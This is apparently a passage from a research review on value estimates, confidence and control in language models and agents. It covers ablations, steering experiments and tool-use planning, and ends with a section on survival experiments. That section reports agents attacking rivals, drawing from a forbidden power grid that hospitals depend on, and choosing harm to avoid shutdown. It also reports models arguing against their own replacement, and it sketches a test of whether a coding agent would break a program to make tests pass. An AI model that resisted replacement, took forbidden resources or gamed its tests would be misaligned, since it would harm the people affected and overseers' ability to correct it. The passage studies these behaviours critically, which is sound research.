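Xu and colleagues tested whether the model needs its value neurons by setting the top 1 per cent of them to zero in one layer at a time. For comparison, they also zeroed randomly chosen units, units that a similar probe used to predict the next token, and units chosen by Wanda, a standard method for finding the important parts of a network. With no units zeroed, the model solved 75.2 per cent of MATH500.

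| Layer | Value neurons zeroed | Random units | Next-token units | Wanda units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |

They then tested the effect of zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 on other tasks. Accuracy fell from 93.0 to 52.8 per cent on school mathematics and from 82.2 to 66.2 per cent on science questions. It changed little on two tests of factual recall, rising from 42.6 to 46.2 per cent on one and falling from 27.2 to 24.2 per cent on the other.

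The model clearly depends on something in these units, but it may not be the value estimate. If the units served only to estimate success, we might expect the model without them to stop too early or persist with hopeless approaches, but still solve many of the easier problems. Accuracy of 1.2 per cent looks more like damage to its mathematical ability, and the same units may well carry information it uses for the mathematics itself.

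Answer length might also explain the contrast with factual recall. Suppose the damage spoils one token in 500, at random. A five-token factual answer would then have a 99 per cent chance of containing no spoiled tokens, and a 500-token solution a 37 per cent chance. The recall tests would show almost no harm, even if the damage had nothing to do with reward. Xu and colleagues could check this with tasks that need long answers but little reasoning, such as copying a long list.

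They call the evidence preliminary and name two possible confounds. Probes trained on different sets of answers might pick out different units, and the value neurons might overlap with units with unusually large activity, which a network could need for many purposes. When they zeroed several kinds of unusually large or influential components in layer 2, accuracy on MATH500 never fell below 65.8 per cent, which makes the second confound less likely in that layer but doesn't rule it out. They also thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication but don't report its results.

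Even an ablation with no side effects would show only that the model needs its value estimate, not how the model uses it. To find out whether the estimate steers the model's behavior, experimenters have to raise or lower it while leaving the rest of the network intact.

### Value before reinforcement learning

Xu and colleagues found value neurons in ordinary instruction-tuned models such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so these neurons aren't unique to reasoning models. In an appendix, they trained separate value probes on the base model Qwen-2.5-7B and on two models that different developers had made from it with verifiable rewards, then compared the top 1 per cent of neurons in each.

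The overlap measure divides the number of units in both sets by the number in at least one. The base model's overlap with the two trained models was 0.283 and 0.290, compared with 0.005 for randomly chosen units. Two sets of equal size with an overlap of 0.283 share about 44 per cent of their units, compared with 1 per cent by chance. The two trained models overlapped slightly less with each other, at 0.236. Some of this overlap may come from units that are unusually active in all three models, but information about success was evidently present before reinforcement learning.

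Pretraining could plausibly produce an internal estimate of success, much as it could produce plans for rhymes. Written solutions often contain remarks such as "this doesn't seem to work", and a model will predict these remarks better if it has some estimate of whether the solution is going well.

Xu and colleagues did not zero the value neurons in the base model, so their comparison covers what the neurons represent but not how they affect accuracy. If zeroing them lowered the base model's accuracy less than the trained model's, allowing for the base model's lower starting point, that would suggest that reinforcement learning had made the model depend on information it already had.

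### Turning confidence up and down

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, come closer to the test missing from the ablations. They studied three open models, each with 32 billion parameters. Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 were trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The third was a Qwen model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, meaning that it learned to reason by imitating text R1 had written.

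Cheng and colleagues looked at answer proposals, the sentences where a model arrives at an answer and could plausibly stop. After each proposal they added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and recorded the probability of each digit. They then averaged the network's activity over 100 proposals with high stated confidence and over 100 with low, and subtracted one average from the other, as Maar and colleagues did with rhymes. Adding or subtracting the resulting direction raises or lowers the model's confidence.

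They then pushed at answer proposals without asking about confidence and measured the probability of a next word that begins a recheck, such as "Wait" or "But". In another test, they kept pushing as the model continued from a proposal partway through its working, and counted how many more proposals it made.

| Model | Probability of a second look, confidence pushed down | Same, pushed up | Later proposals, pushed down | Same, pushed up |
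|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | +0.36 | −0.22 | +6.0 | −6.2 |
| Qwen 3 | +0.42 | −0.22 | +4.9 | −2.0 |
| Distilled Qwen | +0.40 | −0.34 | +3.3 | −4.4 |

On average, lowering confidence made the remaining text about 2,500 tokens longer, and raising it made the text about 1,300 tokens shorter, with little loss of accuracy. But when Cheng and colleagues raised confidence slightly from the start of the reasoning, Olmo 3's accuracy on AIME 2026 fell from 80.8 to 75.8 per cent. Waiting until the model had written 5,000 tokens avoided most of this loss. They suggest that a model made confident too early skips rechecking that it needs to do.

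For comparison, they built another direction directly from behaviour, by subtracting the activity at proposals the model later revisited from the activity at its final proposals. This direction changed the probability of a second look about as strongly, but it hardly changed stated confidence. This asymmetry is consistent with the model using a prediction of success to decide whether to look again, since changing the prediction would then affect the decision, but changing the decision directly would not affect the prediction.

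Cheng and colleagues propose that a model keeps working until it is confident enough, then commits to its answer. If so, the model's confidence is like the temperature reading in a thermostat, and the confidence it needs to stop is like the thermostat's setting. Lowering the model's confidence makes it work longer, just as cooling the thermometer makes the boiler run longer. The confidence is still a value estimate. If these models have a set-point, it is the level of confidence at which they stop, which the experiments were not designed to locate.

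Such a loop would also control the model's confidence, and would affect the correctness of its answer only indirectly. In 84 to 89 per cent of the reasoning chains, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it proposed that answer about five to nine times on average. Most of the rechecks therefore changed nothing except, perhaps, the model's confidence.

The loop can't be the whole explanation, because some chains of thought end with the model giving up and settling on an answer because it has already spent so long. Cheng and colleagues also warn that a model may not normally use this direction as strongly as their interventions do. They altered the model's estimate of success, but a test of control should disturb the work itself, for example by inserting a wrong line into a half-finished solution. If the model normally repaired the line but failed to when its confidence was held artificially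 high, that would show that its estimate of success helps it correct mistakes.

### A correctness signal that doesn't help

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, seem to have found the opposite of Cheng and colleagues' result. They trained a tiny 3-million-parameter model to solve number puzzles by predicting the steps of a search program. The task is to reach a target by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing given numbers, and the model can use a special token to go back to an earlier position. In a simplified version with the numbers 2, 3 and 4 and a target of 24, multiplying 2 by 3 leaves the target within reach, but adding them leaves 5 and 4, which can't be combined to make 24. A program can therefore check at every step whether the current path could still succeed.

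Probes predicted from the network's activity whether the final answer would be right, with an AUC of about 0.94 by the end. Yet shifting that activity toward "correct" did not reliably help. In tests on 256 puzzles, one of the best settings corrected five wrong answers but made three right ones wrong, while another corrected three and made seven wrong. Even directions that Nwadike and colleagues optimised to make right answers more likely brought no consistent gain.

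This is roughly what we should expect if the signal is a value estimate, because making the model overestimate its position gives it no new information about which numbers to combine. Cheng and colleagues measured whether the model stopped or checked again, which an estimate of success could affect. The closest equivalent here would be to push the network toward "hopeless" and count how often it goes back. Nwadike and colleagues report that their interventions changed how often the model went back, but without a consistent pattern. So this model may represent its chances without using them consistently. It was also trained by prediction, which supports the idea that pretraining alone can produce such information.

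### What reinforcement learning adds

Shifting confidence changed the distilled model's behaviour about as much as it changed the behaviour of the other two models. The distilled model had learned from text generated by a model trained with reinforcement learning, but not from the results of its own attempts. Imitating such text was apparently enough to connect confidence with backtracking.

Cheng and colleagues also measured, without intervening, how far the network's activity pointed in the confidence direction each time the model proposed an answer, and compared this with whether the model then committed to that answer. The correlation was 0.49 in Olmo 3 and 0.64 in Qwen 3, but zero in the distilled model. Reinforcement learning may have tied the decision to stop more closely to confidence, but with only three models, which also differ in their developers and training data, the difference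 could have other causes. In the distilled model, too, activity in this direction was related to the probability that the next word would begin a second look at the answer.

Cheng and colleagues propose tracking the direction through the stages of post-training. The OLMo-3 checkpoints would allow this, but the comparison would again need a version of the model given the same amount of extra training on other models' solutions.

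## Agents trained on the results of their actions

When a reasoning model solves a mathematics problem, its input is the question and the text it has already generated. An agent that edits files or searches the web also receives the results of its actions, which may differ from those it predicted.

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) finds much in common between language models and the systems that active inference describes. Both predict their incoming signals and improve by reducing the prediction error. Language models also act, in that people publish their text, carry out their plans and connect their output to other software. In 2023 they mainly lacked a tight loop from acting to perceiving the effects. Developers trained a new generation only about once a year, and most effects of a model's outputs never reached that model. Kulveit and colleagues expected developers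 to close the loop for commercial reasons, and predicted that models would then learn to change the world to fit their predictions, even if nobody set out to make them agents.

### Two loops

The loop can run within a single episode or through training.

Within an episode, the model's weights stay fixed, and the result of each action is added to the input from which the model chooses its next action. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) define this setup in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* and note that agents already routinely work this way when they browse, call tools or edit code.

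In a loop through training, the outcomes of an agent's actions change its weights. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) point out in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* that this kind of reinforcement learning now shapes more and more agents.

Both loops therefore exist today. Kulveit and colleagues had already counted web search and RLHF as minimal versions of them. They found that a path from public use of a model back into its training was still missing, and they foresaw three ways to create one. Developers might train on web pages that earlier models wrote, fine-tune on users' conversations, or update the weights continuously as users reply. An agent whose weights stay fixed while people use it lacks that continuous loop, however many tool results it reads.

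Training on web pages probably would not give a model the drive that Kulveit and colleagues predict. Suppose a model writes that a café serves tacos, the owner adds them because people ask for them, and a later model trains on the new menu. The prediction has come true, but the next-token loss only compares the later model's predictions with the menu. Unlike reinforcement learning, it gives the earlier sentence no credit for having changed the menu. A model could confirm its own predictions like this many times without training ever having favoured an output for its effects.

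### When a guess counts as evidence

Developers can also make an agent by training a model to predict what experts do and then letting it act on its predictions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that this method can fail even when the predictions are perfect.

In a thought experiment, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, in a random order. Someone tells an expert where the prize is, and the expert opens that box. A model trains on records of many such games, which list the box opened and its contents but not what the expert was told. The model correctly learns that, in these records, experts open box 1 half of the time and whichever box they open holds the prize.

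Now the model has to play. Nobody tells it where the prize is, so it samples an action from its predictions and opens box 1 with probability ½. It then predicts, with certainty, that it will find the prize. Write Θ for the prize's location and A for the box opened. The model's reasoning is Bayes' rule applied to an informed expert, who opens box 1 with probability 1 if the prize is there and 0 if it isn't:

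P(Θ = 1 | A = 1) = (1 · ½) / (1 · ½ + 0 · ½) = 1

But the model picked box 1 without knowing anything, so it was equally likely to pick it wherever the prize was. The correct calculation puts ½ in place of both the 1 and the 0:

P(Θ = 1 | do(A = 1)) = (½ · ½) / (½ · ½ + ½ · ½) = ½

The notation do(A = 1) marks an action that the system chose itself rather than one it observed. A traveller who sees a villager take the left-hand path learns something about where the path goes, but if she picks that path by tossing a coin, she learns nothing about it from the toss.

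Asking the model for a game that ends in success does not help, because every recorded game ends with the prize. The model still picks a box at random and still predicts with confidence that the prize is in it.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated five slot machines, one of which pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. Their expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60 per cent of the time, and each of the others 10 per cent. An imitator that treats its own choices as the expert's can become more confident that a machine is the best after losing on it. Choosing a machine multiplies the odds that it is the best, relative to any other machine, by 6 (0.6/0.1). Losing on it multiplies those odds by a third (0.25/0.75), so the two together double them. After one loss, the imitator's belief that the machine is the best rises from 20 to 33 per cent, when it should fall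 to about 8 per cent.

In one simulated run, the imitator played the same bad machine 19 times out of 20 and won five times. It settled on the best machine in only one of three runs, while an imitator that treated its choices as its own actions found the best machine in all three.

In language, the writer's knowledge corresponds to the prize's location. A model that continues a mechanic's report may write that the fault lies in the fuel pump, and then treat its own sentence as the finding of someone who had inspected the car. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm when the rest of the text reveals what the writer knew. The problem also disappears when the writer knows no more than the model.

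Their remedy is to let the model act and have an informed expert say what they would have done in each situation the model reaches. Recordings alone can't provide this in general, because they stop matching the situation as soon as the model does something different. Reinforcement learning provides the missing experience in another way, by training the model on the results of its own choices. When the model opens a box at random, it finds the prize half of the time. Ordinary prediction training on a record of those attempts would teach it the same odds, so on-policy experience is what matters here, rather than reward.

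In a conversation, a model would also have to tell its own words from the user's to treat them differently. The self-recognition that G. and Lindsey reported would be useful for this, although they did not test whether models discount their own guesses.

### Matching and maximising

A model free of this delusion can still act badly if it samples its actions from accurate predictions. As with answers to uncertain questions, prediction training favours choosing each option in proportion to how often it wins, which theorists call probability matching, while a reward favours always choosing the better option. If one option wins 70 per cent of the time and the other wins the remaining 30, a model that matches these probabilities wins 58 per cent of the time, and one that always chooses the better option wins 70 per cent.

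People often match too. *Explaining Human Choice Probabilities with Simple Vector Representations* (2025) describes a guessing game by Koehler and James in which participants knew that a virtual urn held 30 green marbles and 10 red ones. Most matched, which wins 62.5 per cent of the time on average, even though always guessing green wins 75 per cent.

When told to choose between actions with set probabilities, current post-trained models seem to pick the more likely action more often than instructed. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models had to choose between two actions with stated, unequal probabilities, and could see their earlier choices. Following the instructions would have meant taking the less likely action about 166 times in 960 decisions. A Haiku model took it 5 times and a Gemini model 17 times. The experiment does not compare models before and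 after reinforcement learning, so this tendency could have another cause.

### From hedging to decisions

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues made that comparison in a text game small enough that the right action is known at every step. Obstacles block the way out of a room, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if it gets out in time. A key usually opens a locked chest but fails at random one time in five. In a small share of games the lock has changed, so the key never works and another tool, such as a hammer, always does. A failure looks the same to the agent whether it was random or the lock has changed.

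If ν is the share of changed locks, the chance that this lock has changed after k failures is

b(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) · 0.2ᵏ)

If ν is 5 per cent, b is 21 per cent after one failure, 57 per cent after two and 87 per cent after three. When the agent has one try left, the hammer works with probability b and the key with probability 0.8 × (1 − b). The hammer is therefore more likely to work once b passes 44 per cent, which happens here after two failures.

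The base models were small language models trained from scratch on 9 million games played by a scripted player. In the main experiments, they had about 10.7 million parameters. After k failures, the scripted player switched tools with probability b(k), equal to its belief, instead of always choosing the better option. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then trained the models with reinforcement learning that compared attempts within a group, much as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero, and measured how much probability the models gave each of the two tools.

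| How often the lock changes | Failures so far | Chance it has changed | Hammer, base model | Hammer, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| 5% | 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% |
| 30% | 1 | 68% | 67% | 84% |

The base models reproduced the scripted player's hedging almost exactly. Reinforcement learning turned this hedging into something closer to a decision, making the models more likely to switch when switching improved the odds of winning and less likely when it did not. Training might have been expected to make them less likely to switch overall, since the key earns most of the rewards. With two failures and one try left, the base model's mixture would win about 47 per cent of the time, the trained model's 52 per cent, and switching every time 57 per cent. On new problems, training closed between 74 and 95 per cent of the gap in reward between the base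 model and the best possible player.

The trained model's 77 per cent no longer matches the chance that the lock has changed, just as a high probability for an exam answer need not mean that the answer is usually right. The agent compensates when the key fails, as a controller should, but reinforcement learning did not introduce this response. The base model already compensated because the player it imitated had done so, and training made the response more decisive.

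Reinforcement learning could teach the model to switch from the key to the hammer only where the model already tried the hammer often enough. In other versions of the games, most of the games came from a player that kept using the key until it had failed four times, when switching was too late to matter. When the switch appeared in about 1 in 23 of the decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it. None of 90 runs learned it when it appeared in 1 in 232 or fewer, and training reduced the small probability that the base model gave the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

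The expected number of groups of attempts with at least one win using the hammer predicted most of these results. A run with about 35 such groups had an even chance of learning to switch, and a run with about 80 had a 90 per cent chance. This explains why larger groups did worse on the same number of attempts. Suppose the lock has changed in 5 per cent of problems, and an attempt on one of those wins with the hammer 1 per cent of the time. In groups of 4, a run of 102,400 attempts covers 25,600 problems and should produce about 50 successful groups. In groups of 256, it covers only 400 problems and should produce about 18, because further wins in a group that already has one do not increase the count. In the actual experiment, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch with groups of 4, and only 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

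With four or eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that none had learned before, so the barrier was too few attempts. This bears on the dispute over whether reinforcement learning only sharpens what a base model can already do, since the same method either sharpened existing abilities or added a new one, depending on how often attempts succeeded during training.

In the successful runs, the model also learned something more general than a set of separate responses. The researchers tested nine pairs of obstacle and tool. In 53 of 210 runs, the model learned to switch tools on all nine, and in 138 it learned to switch on none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned to try the other tool whenever the usual one failed.

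These are tiny models in an artificial language, and the figure of 35 is specific to this game and training recipe. In a preliminary look at OLMo-3-7B, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that post-training made it switch more after a failure. But the model could not yet play whole games reliably, so they could not run the reinforcement-learning experiment on it.

### Paying for the answer or for each step

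Opening a locked chest takes little planning, but Wu and colleagues used a task in which the right action depends on what the agent will be able to do later. The agent has to identify a hidden target among four by calling tools that return uncertain clues. Each call carries a penalty, the number of calls is limited, and the agent can stop and answer at any time. Its input lists the reliability of every tool, so a program can compute the best action at any point by working backwards from every possible sequence of results.

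A simplified case shows why planning matters. Suppose the target is one of two red items or two blue ones, and the agent may use two tests:

- A colour test gives the colour.
- A red test tells the red items apart but answers at random if the target is blue, and a blue test does the reverse.
- A quick test names the target 60 per cent of the time and otherwise names one of the other three.

An agent that optimises only its next guess takes the quick test, because that gives it a 60 per cent chance of being right, compared with 50 per cent for the colour test. After the quick test, no second test can raise that chance above 73 per cent. An agent that plans ahead takes the colour test first, then the test for that colour, and is always right.

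Wu and colleagues trained small networks on the full task with different rewards. One reward was given only at the end, for a correct answer, minus a penalty for the calls made. Another scored each step by how much closer it brought the agent to a confident answer, without crediting the step for what it made possible later. They then tested the networks in 1,024 situations where the best long-range plan and the best short-sighted choice required different actions.

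| Training | Chose the planner's action | Chose the short-sighted action |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the final answer | 88.7% | 8.1% |
| Reward for each step alone | 11.4% | 86.5% |
| Imitation of the planner | 93.4% | 4.3% |

Reward changed what the networks did with the evidence but hardly affected their estimates of the target. Probes could read the probabilities of the four targets from both reward-trained networks almost equally well, with errors of 0.021 and 0.024, where a useless probe would score roughly 1. We should expect this if a controller uses an epistemic prediction, but Wu and colleagues did not alter the estimates to confirm that the networks use them.

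The researchers raised the number of remaining calls from two to four, without changing any of the evidence, in situations where this should matter to a planner. The best planner moved about 20 per cent of its probability to different actions. The network trained on final answers moved 19 per cent, and the one trained on single steps moved 2 per cent. A fixed routine would have difficulty adjusting to a change in its future options, so this is some of the better evidence that outcome rewards can produce control.

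Scoring each step is harmless if earlier actions get enough credit for later scores. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues varied a discount γ that sets how much later scores count towards an earlier action. Networks chose the planner's action in 7 per cent of the test situations at γ = 0, 49 per cent at 0.7 and 88 per cent at 1, and the average return rose from 0.711 to 0.750. At γ = 1, the gains in confidence over an episode add up to the final confidence minus the starting confidence. Confidence in this experiment was the true probability of being right, so the best actions were the same as under a reward for the answer.

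Imitating the planner also produced such behaviour, and worked slightly better than training on any of the rewards. It avoided the problem with the two boxes because the planner had only the information the network had. Most real tasks have no such planner to imitate, so reward may be the only practical route for them.

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small pretrained model, and described the tools in words. They measured the share of probability that would have to move for the model's choices to match each rule. After training on final answers, the model was closer to the planner (0.13) than to the short-sighted rule (0.19). After training on single steps, it was closer to the short-sighted rule (0.11) than to the planner (0.27). The pattern held after rewording but was much less clear than in the smaller networks. The task was still artificial, since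 the prompt gave every tool's exact reliability and the model could only pick from a list of actions.

### Control needs prediction

The planner's action depends on what each tool is likely to return, so an agent that plans well must have absorbed those probabilities somehow. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a general version of this. They consider an agent that can pursue chains of up to n sub-goals, and that achieves any such goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. From the agent's choices alone, one can then work out the probability P that an action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

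√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method gives the agent goals of the form "achieve this or that", where it can't do both. The option it pursues shows which it is more likely to achieve, much as you could estimate a gambler's odds from the bets she accepts. For a true probability of 0.5 and a δ of 0.1, the error in the estimate is at most 0.24 when n is 11 and 0.07 when n is 101.

An agent that optimizes only for the next step need not have a model of the world. Richens and colleagues show that such an agent can act perfectly even though the probabilities cannot be determined from its choices. It may still have a model, and the networks that Wu and colleagues trained on single steps tracked the evidence well.

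The result improves on Conant and Ashby's theorem about regulators, under which a constant response could count as a model. However, the proof covers only agents that fully observe a finite world whose rules never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their world. Both the result and its extension concern what an agent's behaviour encodes, and they leave open whether the agent consults a model when it plans.

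The theorem also shows only that a capable agent must have learned to predict, not that a system that predicts perfectly must pursue anything. A base model may predict exactly what a lever does and still have no tendency to pull it. Accurate predictions inside a language-model agent are therefore not evidence that it is merely a predictor, nor is a world model inside a base model evidence that it is a controller. If reinforcement learning turns predictors into controllers, it does so by training them to use their predictions to choose actions, and the predictions must remain epistemic to be useful for that.

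### The task or the score

A controller needs a variable to control, which for an agent trained on outcomes might be the state of its task or the score that developers attached to the task. In the game with the chest, the two coincide because the reward is for leaving the room. In the tool experiment, they differed. Networks trained on single steps tracked the evidence well enough to do better on the actual task than they did, but they took the actions that the step score favoured. Training had shaped them to the score, as it shapes a chat assistant to the reward model.

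But a trained agent usually can't regulate its score as a thermostat regulates its reading, because it doesn't receive the score as input. Wu and colleagues, for example, kept rewards out of the agent's input. An agent can compensate only for changes it can detect, such as an error message or its own uncertainty, so whatever it controls must be something detectable that accompanied reward during training. For a coding agent, both the program's behaviour and a report that all the tests have passed would qualify.

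To find out whether an agent controls the program's behaviour or the test report, an experimenter has to make the two conflict. One could add a test that demands the wrong result, ask the agent for a working program, and let it edit every file. An agent that controls the program's behaviour should keep the program correct and report or repair the faulty test. One that controls the test report should make the report show every test passing by whichever change is easiest, even if that breaks the program. An agent that only has coding habits might do either, so the experimenter would also need to block its usual methods and see whether it found another way to the same result.

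## Language-model agents that can run out of energy or money

Some experiments give a language-model agent a supply of energy or money that its actions use up, and stop the agent when the supply runs out. This supply resembles one of Ashby's essential variables, such as blood sugar. Unlike a coding agent, which only has to keep a program working, such an agent also has to maintain its own supply.

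### Energy on a grid

In Sugarscape, a simulation Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell published in 1996, simple agents gather a resource to stay alive. Masumori and Ikegami's *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) uses a version on a 30×30 grid in which a language model chooses each agent's actions. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move, 1 to stay put and 150 to produce offspring, and it gains 50 by stepping onto an energy source. When an agent runs out of energy, it dies and the program removes it.

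At each step, the model receives text listing the agent's energy, its age in "steps survived", what is nearby, and notes from earlier steps. It replies with its thoughts and a move, and it can also give energy to another agent or attack one. The prompt explains these rules but never tells the agent to survive.

The models found food when it was available. A lone GPT-4.1 agent reached nearly 3,000 units of energy in 200 steps, although moving at every step would have used only 400. In a world with many agents, those run by GPT-4.1-mini settled down once they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, while those run by GPT-4o kept exploring. Settling down looks more like regulation than endless gathering does. A proper test would be to take energy away from the settled agents and see whether they went back to foraging.

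Masumori and Ikegami tested extreme scarcity by placing two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials. Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt lowered the rate to 16.7 per cent. Claude-3.5-Haiku never attacked, and it gave energy away in 83.3 per cent of trials with the ordinary prompt and in all trials with the added sentence. An attack could only postpone death, since an agent that stays still lasts about 20 steps and the other agent's energy would add at most 20 more, but the agents could not know that no energy sources would ever appear.

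In another experiment, the agent's instructions were to go north and collect treasure within 20 steps. In one version, a poison area lay in the way, and the prompt included a warning that an agent stepping into it would soon die. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude-3.5-Haiku complied in 33.3 per cent of trials. GPT-4.1, Claude-Sonnet-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro complied in every trial.

### What six trials can show

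Masumori and Ikegami don't state how many trials they ran, but it was probably six for each result, because every percentage is a multiple of one sixth. Claude-Sonnet-4 shared energy in 16.7 per cent of trials and averaged 0.333 transfers per trial, with a standard deviation of 0.816. One trial with two transfers and five with none would give those numbers. The results below assume six trials.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked ("game") | Shared | Shared ("game") | Complied despite poison |
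|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Five attacks in six trials are compatible with a true rate between about 36 and 99 per cent. If the sentence about a game had no effect, chance would still split GPT-4o's six attacks between the two prompts at least this unevenly about 8 per cent of the time. The sentence probably did have an effect, since Gemini-2.5-Flash also stopped attacking, but we can't tell from these numbers how large it was. (Masumori and Ikegami's text reverses the Gemini-2.5-Flash result given in their table.) They also conclude that larger models are more aggressive, which is hard to reconcile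 with the fact that GPT-4.1 and Claude-Sonnet-4 never attacked.

We would expect a model with a general drive to stay alive to protect itself in both experiments. GPT-4o roughly did, attacking when energy was scarce and mostly avoiding the poison. Gemini-2.5-Pro attacked in half of its trials in one experiment but walked into the poison in all six trials of the other. Claude-3.5-Haiku gave away energy it needed, yet usually refused to enter the poison.

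Models that refused to enter the poison may not have been putting survival ahead of the task. GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro advanced 14 squares on the safe route but averaged fewer than 7 with poison in the way, which suggests that they died before reaching the treasure. If so, an agent that cared only about the treasure would also have had no reason to go in. The poison explains little of GPT-4o-mini's low compliance, because the model complied in only half of the safe trials as well, a difference of one trial.

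### A survival instinct or a role

Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to pretraining. People often write about getting food, avoiding danger and competing with rivals, and a model that learns to predict this writing may absorb the decision-making habits behind it. This explanation is plausible, but the study tested eight post-trained chat models and no base model, so we can't tell from it whether pretraining produced the behaviour, or whether reinforcement learning strengthened or weakened it.

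The main rival explanation, role-play, also starts from pretraining. Shanahan and colleagues point out that most characters who say "I" in the training text are human and want to live, and that science fiction is full of machines that turn against people to save themselves. Just as an actor can beg for his life on stage without being afraid, a model can play such a character without any concern for its own survival.

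Shanahan and colleagues also ask what such a character would be trying to preserve. It might be the hardware, the process serving all current users, the single conversation, or a saved state that someone could restart later. An animal's body mostly determines the answer, but a language model has to get one from its prompt and training text. In the Sugarscape experiment, the prompt identified the thing at risk as a numbered agent on a grid. The network that chose the attacks would keep running on the developer's servers no matter which agent died.

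The prompt also suggested a story, since it included the option to "attack and kill" other agents and a request for the agent's "thoughts and feelings". Masumori and Ikegami report similar behaviour in preliminary trials that replaced "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or "attack" alone, but those prompts still described agents that could die.

They interpret GPT-4o's restraint in the "game" as evidence that its other attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. This interpretation has some merit, since a person who would fight over food in a famine may share it in a board game. But the agent was in a simulation under both prompts, with the same energy settings and rule about death. The added sentence changed only how the situation was described, and a model playing a part would respond to that too.

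Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, varied the role more directly. They asked models whether to replace an AI system with one that scored slightly better on average. Each model answered once as the existing system and once as the proposed replacement, with the same scores both times. Thirteen of the 23 models favoured their assigned system in more than 40 per cent of scenarios, recommending against replacement when they were the existing system and for it when they were the new one. The rate ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4.

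Migliarini and colleagues call this self-preservation bias. But the same network generated the arguments for both systems, so the bias depended on the role the prompt assigned. It also shrank when the prompt described the new system as a continuation of the old one.

### Scarcity with survival as the stated goal

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) is the closest thing to a replication of the Sugarscape study. It reports 570 simulations with 11 models. In each simulation, four agents run by the same model had to last 13 turns. Each agent lost 1 unit of power per turn and left the simulation permanently at zero. Agents could draw on a shared battery or take 10 units at a time from a power grid, although they were warned in the prompt that using the grid would deprive hospitals and homes. Unlike the Sugarscape agents, they had survival as an explicit goal.

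Scarcity changed the behaviour of five of the 11 models. Agents run by Qwen-2.5-72B, for instance, tapped the forbidden grid an average of 31.3 times per simulation when power was scarce and 19.7 times when it was plentiful. Four agents need 52 units between them to last 13 turns. In the plentiful condition they started with enough, but still took about 197 units from the grid. If the agents were regulating their power, we would expect them to tap the grid more when power was scarce, as they did, but also to stop when they had enough.

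Claude-3.5-Haiku almost never tapped the grid, which fits its peaceful record in Sugarscape. But hardly any model shared power, although Claude-3.5-Haiku had shared in nearly every Sugarscape trial. How often the models share may depend partly on how easy it is. Here both agents had to travel to the same place before one could give power to the other, whereas in Sugarscape an agent could share by writing one line in its reply.

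Mohammadi and Yavari then added two more scores for each agent, one that rose when it tapped the grid and one that rose when it cooperated or joined the others. When a score was high, the program described it to the agent as a feeling, for example "I feel a strong sense of guilt". Under scarcity, these messages reduced Qwen-2.5-72B's use of the grid from 60 to 13 per cent of turns. This effect was larger than that of the change from plenty to scarcity, and the network's weights stayed the same throughout.

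*Survival Games* (2025), an earlier simulation of one robot and two humans short of food, also varied the prompt, comparing one that encouraged the robot to keep everyone alive with one that put the robot's own survival first. Mohammadi and Yavari say it showed that the models were highly susceptible to such prompts, though it ran each combination of model and prompt only three times.

*Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 written dilemmas in which the ethical choice might lead to the agent's shutdown and the harmful choice would protect it. In one test, Qwen3-8B made the harmful choice 8.2 per cent of the time. This rose to 46.4 per cent when the prompt added that the agent's mission came first and that it could do nothing more once shut down. Reminding the model of the good its work did for society raised the rate only to 14.6 per cent. The larger increase came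 from presenting survival as a means to completing the task, rather than as something valuable for its own sake.

Lu and colleagues also found a direction in the network's activity associated with self-preservation. Pushing the activity along that direction made harmful choices more common, and pushing it the opposite way made them less common. So these models have an internal state that affects such choices. The role-play explanation also predicts this, because a model has to represent how much a character wants to live in order to write what that character would do.

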